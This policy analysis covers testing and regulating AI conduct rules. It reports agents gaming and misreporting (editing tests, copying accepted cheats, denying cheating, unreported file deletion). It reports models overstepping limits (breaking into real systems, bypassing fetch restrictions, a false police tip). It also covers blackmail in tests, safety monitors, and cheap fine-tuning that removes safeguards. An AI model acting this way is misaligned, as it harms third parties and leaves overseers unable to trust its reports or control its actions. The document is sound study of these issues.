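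Anthropic scores its models differently. According to an outside summary, *Constitutional Adherence*, a second model is briefed on 40 areas of the constitution and invents situations in which a generically well-behaved model would act differently from what Anthropic wants. Each transcript receives scores from −3 (a clear violation) to +3 on 15 dimensions. These scores can help a developer improve a model's character, but an average of them could easily hide rare breaches that a regulator would need to know about. If 99 transcripts scored +1 and one scored −3, the average would be 0.96.

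In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan proposes that developers report how closely their models follow the published rules and how they ensure this. That would be a good start, but each company would still choose its own test, so the results would be no easier to compare than those for Claude and GPT above.

### Rules that conflict

An audit can count a violation when the fault lies in the rule. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took pairs of values from a list of more than 3,000 and had models write requests that put the two values in conflict. In one, a user about to face the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs. Twelve models from four companies answered the more than 300,000 scenarios that remained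 after filtering. In over 70,000 of these, most of the models diverged substantially from one another.

The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed public specification at the time. (Three of the five researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.) All five models failed in 1.1% of a random sample of 1,000 scenarios. They all failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most with one another, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

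If five models give quite different answers and none complies, the rules may leave no compliant answer. The Model Spec, for example, told models to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid giving dangerous information. When a request could come from a researcher or an attacker, refusing broke the first instruction and answering broke the second. Zhang and colleagues found real contradictions in the rules when they read examples, though shared training could also explain some of the cases where all the models failed.

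The scenarios were built to force trade-offs, so conflicts will be less common in ordinary use. But a regulator that made a company's whole rulebook binding would make its contradictions binding too. It would do better to choose a few duties and state which takes priority when they conflict. That approach suits some documents better than others. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that clear rules are more transparent in advance, but it relies heavily on the model's judgement, which leaves an inspector less fixed text to check.

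The opposite problem is a rule that a poor answer can satisfy. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five OpenAI models complied with the rules by refusing. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. A regulator that counted only violations would score them equally, even though the answers with suggestions are much more useful to a frightened person.

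### Graders that disagree

People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so another language model usually grades them. Zhang and colleagues gave the same 5,000 answers to three graders. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%. If the law set a limit of 40%, the company would exceed it when graded by Claude 4 Sonnet but not when graded by either of the others.

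Pairs of graders agreed about 72% of the time on average, but graders that flagged 40% of answers at random would agree 52% of the time. The usual statistic, Fleiss' kappa, accounts for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42. Zhang and colleagues call this moderate.

Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules rather than carelessness. In one case, a user asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the answer correctly listed other science topics. The o3 grader found no false statement and passed the answer, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for leaving out two well-established theories. Human judges could easily disagree in the same way about whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

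Graders can also agree on a verdict that works against a rule's purpose. OpenAI had a rule about preventing imminent harm that required the model to give a disclaimer and general advice instead of prescribing a solution. In one case that Ahmed and colleagues examined, the models explained how to perform CPR, and the graders marked them as non-compliant. The graders followed the rule's wording, but the models' answers were more useful than the ones it required. If companies were fined for each such answer, they would have a reason to stop their models from explaining CPR.

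One remedy is to treat disagreement between graders as a sign that a rule is badly drafted. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two methods from American law. The first gives the grader instructions for interpreting a rule, like the principles courts use to read statutes. The second rewrites the rule so that different readers apply it more consistently. Both methods gave promising early results. Before a duty took effect, a regulator could have several graders mark a few thousand answers, then revise the rules they disagreed about.

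Automated graders do much better when the forbidden act is unambiguous. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested whether a model could detect cheating by coding agents, such as editing the tests that check their work. They compared the model's judgments with human review and found it highly effective in clear cases. So the problem lies more in vague duties than in automated grading itself.

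Even a good grader can greatly overstate a low violation rate. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 100 of 100,000 answers. A grader that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant answers would flag 90 real violations and 999 false ones, for an apparent rate of 1.09%, about 11 times the true rate. Human reviewers should therefore read the flagged answers, and also a sample of the rest to estimate how many violations the grader missed.

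The regulator should publish how well its graders agree. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, already calls for this when humans mark open-ended answers. Publishing agreement is at least as necessary when models mark legal tests.

### One set of answers, several rates

The harms that current law covers least, such as emotional dependence, are also the hardest to test for. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists and trust-and-safety staff to write a design code for chatbots that forbids, among other things, unprompted flattery, invented personal experiences and tactics for prolonging a conversation. To test compliance with it, they searched 3.2 million real messages to ChatGPT for ones that had drawn such behaviour, and added rewritten versions of others. The resulting test has 969 opening messages and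 3,147 checks, because one message can test several requirements.

The tests covered 26 models. Grok 3 violated 67.3% of the checks, the most of any model, while Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, violated 13.8%, the fewest. The violation rate barely changed across the three Claude Opus models from 2026, from 30.8% to 28.6%. Giving models more time to reason did not help. Companies can evidently reduce violations a great deal, but greater capability alone does not eliminate them.

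Grok 4.7's rate looks much worse when counted by message, with at least one requirement broken on 32.2% of the messages. Both figures come from the same answers, so a rule that set a maximum rate would have to define what counts as one case.

The average also does not show the worst failure, which was in disclosing that the model was an AI when the user seemed to treat it as a person. Even Grok 4.7 violated 53.1% of these checks. An on-screen notice might satisfy the AI Act's duty to tell users they are dealing with AI, but it would not change these results, because the checks covered only what the model wrote.

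The ranking of models hardly changed when a different company's model graded them. This is more encouraging than the disagreement over the Model Spec, and the narrower requirements probably helped. But a strict grader and a lenient one can rank the models the same way and still differ on which models' rates exceed 20%.

These percentages do not show how often models fail in everyday use, because Huang and colleagues selected for difficulty by keeping only checks that at least one of three older models had failed. A test like this can compare models efficiently, but a regulator would need other evidence to estimate how many users a failure affects.

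### Agents that cheat

AI agents act as well as write answers, and it is sometimes easier to tell whether an action broke a rule than whether an answer did. The best-studied example is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan on 1 December 2026, includes results for 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

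Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of the scenarios, an ordinary office task in which an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent met its target by deleting a large file that another team was still using, and it finished without reporting the deletion.

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, so the test separates the best models from the worst. It is less precise for models in between. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so if the legal limit were 5%, the test couldn't show whether Anthropic had met it.

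Gray Swan averages the results over the 25 scenarios, so each one is worth four percentage points. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. The first model's developer could fix a specific weakness, while the second's would have a general problem that is hard to trace. A regulator would need the results for each scenario to tell the two cases apart.

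A good result on one behaviour is also weak evidence about another, so a regulator would need a separate test for each duty. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, but they cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Even a low failure rate may not be enough to prevent deliberate misuse. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical weapons, GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 1.4% of single attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can ban a user who keeps trying, but a limit on this behaviour should still account for how many times an attacker can try.

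### The same model in different conditions

A test's instructions can greatly change its result. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. In each exercise, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system. Some agents cheated by looking up the published solution or reading the answer from the files that ran the test. The cheating rate was 33.0% with the ordinary instructions and 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

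Eight models still passed exercises by cheating under the strict instructions, and four cheated more after a warning. Some of the cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. Each model did each exercise only once under each set of instructions, so even a model that never cheated in its 23 runs could have a true cheating rate as high as 12%.

NIST, the US standards agency, had found far less cheating on similar exercises. It identified only four runs in which an agent had used an online solution, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, which Kouremetis puts at 0.3% of the records. The two audits covered different models, and Kouremetis also counted other kinds of cheating, so the gap does not mean that either was careless. But a company and its critics could each honestly cite a different audit.

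NIST recommends closing loopholes in the tasks and putting clear rules in the instructions. This is good advice for measuring skill, because an agent that looks up the answer has not shown that it can hack. A test of a conduct rule may need to keep the loopholes, because customers often give vague instructions and leave passwords where an agent can find them, and a regulator wants to know what the agent does then. The test should use the same system prompt and tools as the product, and instructions that real customers might write.

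An inspector has to look at the record of what the agent did, because asking the model whether it cheated doesn't help much. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most denied it when asked.

### When one agent sees another cheat

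Companies increasingly have many agents work together, but most tests examine one at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that testing agents individually can be misleading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and fixed the design, sample size and main comparisons of each experiment before running it.

Every agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests contained a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code to fit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent could pass the faulty test only by breaking these rules. This is a clever design because a program can find nearly all the agents that may have broken the rules without interpreting anything.

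Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its cheating rate depended heavily on what the agent could see:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, with a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| In a team whose shared record shows only honest work | 4% |
| In a team whose shared record shows an accepted cheat | 94% |
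| In a team where an AI reviewer has judged a teammate's cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same in all these situations. A regulator that tested a single agent would have recorded a 7% cheating rate and might have approved a product that cheated almost every time once a teammate had got away with cheating. One ordinary-looking sentence about how the system accepts work also changed the cheating rate substantially, even for an agent working alone.

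Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take the word "accepted" as permission, or they may simply learn from the teammate's code how to pass. Both probably contribute, since agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was marked accepted in the record, but many also copied cheats marked rejected.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in the networks. By the last round on the first problem, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings. Warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted a cheat. A conduct rule could therefore require a company to check work properly before showing it to other agents as approved. An inspector could verify those checks more easily than the agents' motives.

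Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test in all of them. By the 3/*n* formula, its true rate of cheating in this situation could still be as high as about 3.5%, but seeing the cheat clearly influenced it far less than it influenced the OpenAI model. Vaid cautions that the models' ranking may depend on the setting, since another group found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

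The 94% result shows that a test of one agent can greatly understate how often the same agent cheats in a team. It does not estimate how often teams of agents cheat at work, because all the experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

Although cheating was clearly defined, only 78% of the cases Vaid's detector flagged in the first experiment were real cheats. After a revision, more than 99% were. Vaid also used language models that were not told the experimental condition to read every flagged answer and a random tenth of the others. A regulator could use the same procedure, with people checking some of the models' verdicts.

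### Tuning to a known test

Once a test has legal consequences, companies will train for it. This can be harmless, as when a driving school teaches people to check their mirrors. But a company can also teach a model to handle the test questions without changing how it handles similar ones, as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only in the laboratory. Some models can also recognise that they are in a test and behave better than in real use.

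The best protection is to test with questions the company hasn't seen. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026 but kept back 229 longer conversations. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had the two lowest violation rates on both sets, so their progress went beyond the published messages. But the hidden conversations came from the same source and tested the same requirements, so they would not reveal whether a model had learned only this style of test.

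Entirely new situations are a harder test of compliance. Anthropic had reported substantial progress on a well-known test in which models sometimes resorted to blackmail. When its researchers later tried new simulated workplaces, they still found concerning behaviour. The earlier progress may have been real, but it did not extend to everything the original test was meant to represent.

In separate work, Anthropic used models whose initial training had finished before it published the blackmail test, so their training data could not have included accounts of it. This works for research on older models, but a regulator has to judge new ones, whose training data may include every published test and a lot of commentary on them.

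Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for this reason. But the questions become less secret with use, because most frontier models run on their makers' servers, where a company can look at the questions as they arrive. A regulator could send its questions through ordinary accounts, mixed in with other traffic, and replace them regularly. If it replaced all of them at once, it couldn't tell whether a model had improved or the new questions were easier. Keeping perhaps a third from one round to the next would allow a comparison.

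The regulator could publish the questions it retires so that outsiders could check whether they were fair. NIST similarly suggests sharing a representative part of test records and holding back the rest. The regulator would also have to retire any question it showed to a company facing a fine.

### Sampling real conversations

A regulator could avoid artificial questions by checking a random sample of real conversations. A company can't tune its model to conversations that haven't happened yet, and the sample would include the unusual spellings, long histories and half-finished thoughts that test writers tend to leave out.

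Compliance is hard to measure because the relevant conversations are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a suicidal message, and the model misses 1% of these messages. A random sample of a million conversations would include about 100 such messages and perhaps one miss. The company would have to search about 30 million conversations to collect 3,000 relevant messages.

The inspector would need a program to pick out conversations likely to involve suicide. If the program flagged only obvious messages, it would leave out the ones the model was most likely to miss. The inspector would therefore also have to check a sample of the rejected conversations, most of which would have nothing to do with suicide. Because people would be reading very private material, the law would need to say who may read it and what they may keep.

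OpenAI already builds tests from real use. It reported GPT-5.4 Thinking's results on conversations representing difficult examples from production, because models had scored almost perfectly on its older tests. It chose cases that earlier models had handled badly and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A regulator could use difficult cases to compare versions and randomly chosen ones to estimate how often users encounter the problem.

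### Outside auditors

Most public safety figures still come from the companies themselves, and companies choose which tests to report. An outside auditor could run tests the company did not choose. Gray Swan does this for its public tracker and, according to Faisal, pays for those tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it faces the same temptation as financial auditors to keep clients happy. A regulator could reduce that temptation by assigning the auditor and setting the fee.

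Access matters as much as independence. An outsider with an ordinary account can measure what the product does, but may not know which model answered or whether a filter blocked the reply. With access to the company's systems, an auditor could test the model with and without its filters, read the record of an agent's actions and see whether staff had already found the failures it found. It could also check that users were getting the version it tested.

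## What observation of deployed models shows about change

The main doubt about setting rules for AI models in advance is that a test measures one version of a model, which the company may have replaced by the time a rule takes effect. Several well-documented episodes since 2023 give an idea of how fast behaviour changes, who notices, and how quickly a company can undo the change.

### Changes that users noticed

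The first widely read study of the problem, now mostly of historical interest, was *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of sensitive questions that the model answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. The share of its programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code and the test counted them as errors.

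An early draft also reported that GPT-4 had almost lost the ability to recognise prime numbers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in that test was prime. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the model's default answer had changed but its arithmetic had not got worse. A regulator comparing two versions could easily make the same mistake by looking only at the scores.

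On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, encourage their anger and endorse impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

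Users complained at once. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, two days after the rollout, and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A rule already in place that required testing every version for sycophancy would have applied to the decision OpenAI got wrong, without anyone having to predict that thumbs-up ratings would cause the sycophancy.

Changes to its instructions twice caused Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to misbehave. In May 2025 someone at xAI changed the system prompt without authorisation, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In July, new instructions told it not to be afraid of offending people, and it praised Hitler. xAI said those instructions had been live for 16 hours. The day after Grok praised Hitler, a Turkish court ordered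 a block on some of its posts, but xAI was already deleting them.

Regulators played a larger part in the third episode. In late December 2025 users found that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing, although Reuters reporters could still get such images in early February. The European Commission opened a case under the DSA on 26 January.

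Pressure from governments probably sped up the restrictions, though xAI also faced a lot of public anger. The laws that mattered in January were general ones already in force. The EU's specific ban on such systems began to apply almost 11 months after the restrictions, which is quick for EU legislation.

### Fixed failures and new ones

Companies can also improve a model's behaviour quickly between versions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises part of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the report a company publishes with a new model). On one test of reckless behaviour by agents, Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier. But in coding tasks where the testers wrote the start of the model's answer, Mythos Preview still acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, compared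 with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6.

The failures also change. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced its models' blackmail attempts in tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil, and says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models. The newer failures Anthropic found in simulated workplaces were different. Agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human to act for them. A rule against blackmail would have been obsolete within about a year, whereas a rule against deceiving the people an agent works for would have covered both the old failures and most of the new ones.

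### Claude on real websites

In 2026 Anthropic's models also did things on other people's websites that nobody had authorised. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of case:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
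- It used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

The models were doing tests or internal work for Anthropic, so these cases don't show how often customers' agents behave this way. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company considered the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the cases were what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

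The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026 it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip saying it remembered someone in the area who matched the description, though the page gave no description. The website marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it.

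Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's instructions, which were detailed rules of the kind a regulator might write. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. An instruction not to give real people false information would have covered this case without mentioning forms.

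Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. By Fortune's dates the delay was longer, since Anthropic told police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. No state law seems to have required Anthropic to tell them at all. SB 53's reporting duty covers critical safety incidents, and a false tip in a spam folder is far less serious.

An earlier and more serious incident took longer to find. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises and found three in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, from January. They then searched 481 million transcripts.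 A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude's review of those found no further cases as severe.

In all four incidents, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. This explains much of Claude's behaviour, but not all of it. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged the greater risk of harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

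The UK's AI Security Institute, an outside tester, noticed the next problem in a hacking exercise it gave Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic responded by adding a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the program blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October findings, the company also began changing its training and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

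OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o after four days because millions of people could see the problem. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months because nobody had read the log that recorded it. Quick correction therefore depends mostly on someone finding the problem, and for agents that work out of sight, a duty to search the logs may achieve more than a deadline for repairs. Anthropic's record also looks bad here partly because the company searched for problems and published what it found, whereas a company that never looked would have had nothing to report.

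### What METR could check

To know whether a company's monitoring works, a regulator has to see the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or habits that their developers did not intend. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

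METR based its review solely on the internal version of the report, so it could check whether the argument was coherent but not whether the evidence behind it was accurate. Examples that appear only in that version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

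METR's access has since improved. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that from 15 October six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing.

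That is far more than an outsider with an ordinary account can learn, but it depends on Anthropic's agreement. The DMA lets the Commission demand such material without the company's agreement. A regulator with the same power over AI companies would still have to keep companies' trade secrets confidential, so the public would probably have to trust its summary.

Outside reviews also tend to lag behind the models. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By then, Anthropic had given selected organisations access to the much stronger Mythos Preview. METR (2026) also did a preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR had ten business days of access for its own tests, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

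### Legal time and release cycles

Anthropic released at least eight models between February and November 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Some came out together, so releases came about every two months. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra a year later, with at least four numbered versions in between.

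The companies also revise their own rules often. OpenAI published five dated versions of its Model Spec between February and December 2025, and Anthropic replaced its constitution for Claude in January 2026. The August risk report lists changes since the previous report in the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological or chemical weapons.

Capabilities are growing quickly as well. METR measures them with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) during a procedure that takes *t* months. The table applies that formula, and the rate of one release every two months,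 to procedures under the platform laws.

| Procedure | Length | Releases by one company | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA: longer notice period for a ranking change | 6 weeks | 0 or 1 | 1.3 times |
| DMA: specification decision | 6 months | 3 | 3 times |
| CMA: Fair Ranking, from draft to effect | 10.6 months | 5 | 8 times |
| DMA: Android features, from opening to effect | 18 months | 9 | 32 times |
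| DMA: Google Search case, from opening to fine | 28 months | 14 | about 220 times |

On these figures, an assistant that could handle a one-hour task when the Commission opened the Android case would handle 32-hour tasks by the time rivals got access. The last row is the least realistic, because few trends this steep hold for 28 months.

METR's time horizon comes largely from software tasks whose answers a program can check, and models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The time horizon also measures skill at only 50% reliability, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an accurate figure for 99% would take many more tasks. Conduct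 rules often concern failures rarer than one in a hundred, so a model's time horizon is a poor guide to how well it obeys them.

Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to break a rule. Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. Suppose the rate is 0.01% for each action, and actions are independent. An agent that takes 100 actions per task has about a 1% chance of at least one breach per task. If tasks become 32 times longer and require 3,200 actions, the chance rises to about 27%, even though the rate per action is unchanged. A limit on the violation rate would therefore need to specify whether it applies to each action or to each task.

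The DMA requires a compliance report once a year, which for Anthropic would mean one report for every six releases. Anthropic already publishes a system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months, so requiring a report with each release would not be a big change.

### What changes quickly and what may not

Some duties are likely to outlast many versions. In 2018, California passed a law that forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Bots were primitive then, but nobody has had to rewrite the law for ChatGPT. Honesty about being an AI also remains a problem. In tests by Huang and colleagues, even the best model often failed to correct users who treated it as a person.

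A duty to respect access limits looks similarly durable. The incidents of 2026 involved an early Opus 4.6, Mythos 5 and Haiku 4.5, and the methods ranged from attacking servers to shortening links. In most of the incidents, though, the model broke the same duty to stay within the access it had been given. A regulator that listed forbidden methods would have had to keep adding to the list.

A duty to stop when told also makes sense for any agent, but its details will change. If a user tells an agent to stop halfway through a bank transfer, stopping at once might be worse than finishing or reversing the payment. If the agent belongs to a team of 200, someone has to decide whether the command also applies to the others. An inspector could test these cases, though the right tests would probably change every year.

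People draw two opposite conclusions from this. One is that models change too fast for rules written in advance. At the pace of the Google Search case, a regulator would be issuing findings about retired models. Anthropic warns in the risk report that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. A detailed rule can also do harm once it is outdated, if companies keep spending money on an old test that they could have spent on new risks.

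The other conclusion is that rapid change makes broad duties more useful, provided the regulator can revise the tests quickly. After-the-fact enforcement is even slower, and the regulator ends up judging an old model. A broad duty applies to a new version from the day it is released, even if the regulator has not heard of it.

The evidence fits the second view better for honesty and access limits, and the first view for rules that name a technique, a score or a product type. But companies can argue for years about what the ordinary words in a broad duty mean, as the DMA disputes show. Anthropic's link-shortening case would start such an argument. A company could say that its model had only used a public service to open a public page, and the regulator would reply that the fetching tool had limits for a reason. Someone would have to settle the dispute within weeks, but the only procedure in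 the table that is fast enough is the CMA's notice period, which does not resolve disputes.

### Models that the company cannot update

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because the model ran on OpenAI's servers. If the company had released those weights for download, every copy would have kept flattering people until its owner chose to replace it.

Removing safeguards from a downloaded model is cheap. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 on further training for Meta's then-largest downloadable model. Afterwards, the model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests. Meta had trained it to refuse such requests, but people who had the file could undo that training.

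A rule can still apply at two points. Before release, a regulator can require the company to test what the model could do if misused. OpenAI did this in 2025 for its downloadable gpt-oss models, by training them to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. After release, the rule can bind a business that offers the model to the public, because that business can change the system prompt, add filters or switch models. The rule can't do much about someone who runs the model at home. This limit hardly matters for flattery, since few people will install a chatbot to be flattered, but it matters a lot for weapons, where the decision to release the weights is the last one a regulator can influence.

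Customers can also change a model that stays on its maker's servers, because many companies let business customers train a private version on their own examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Even harmless training data weakened the safeguards somewhat. The maker can screen training data and close abusive accounts, but harmless data would pass the screening.

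The AI Act does not deal with this well. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a business that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training on ten examples uses a negligible fraction of that. The threshold sensibly exempts a small firm that teaches a model its product names, but it is based on computing power rather than the effect on behaviour. A conduct rule would be better based on whether the customer's version still passes the original model's test, which the maker could run automatically whenever a customer finished training.

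AI companies also let business customers stay on a specific dated version, so that the customers' products don't change without warning, and keep that version running for months after a newer one appears. A bank that has checked its help desk against one version has good reason to keep using it. But a fix in the newest model then doesn't reach every user, and a regulator testing ChatGPT or Claude in its maker's app could be testing a different model from the one answering the bank's customers.

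## One obligation drafted and tested against model updates

No country has a law that sets out what an AI agent must do when a website shuts it out. This draft illustrates how a regulator could write one. Its single duty is that an agent that meets an access restriction must stop and report it, and must not work around it. The example is based on Claude's unauthorised actions on real websites in 2026.

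Laws against hacking don't settle the matter. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent that entered customers' Amazon accounts at their request, allegedly without identifying itself as AI. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), an American appeals court lifted an injunction against Perplexity on 4 August 2026. The agent worked through the customer's own computer, so the court held that the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's servers. The ruling is preliminary and leaves contract claims open. The result might differ for an agent that contacts websites from its maker's servers, whereas a conduct duty would bind the company in both cases.

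### The draft

The numbers are guesses that a real regulator would have to justify.

1. Coverage: The duty binds any company whose agents carry out more than 10 million tasks a month on websites it does not own. A company that passes this number must tell the regulator within two months.
2. Restriction: This means a password, fee, token or bot check, a refusal by a server, a machine-readable instruction to automated visitors, or a limit set by the user or the company. It counts only if the agent had reason to notice it.
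3. Working around: An agent works around a restriction if it gains the access that the restriction withheld, by any route, without permission from someone entitled to give it.
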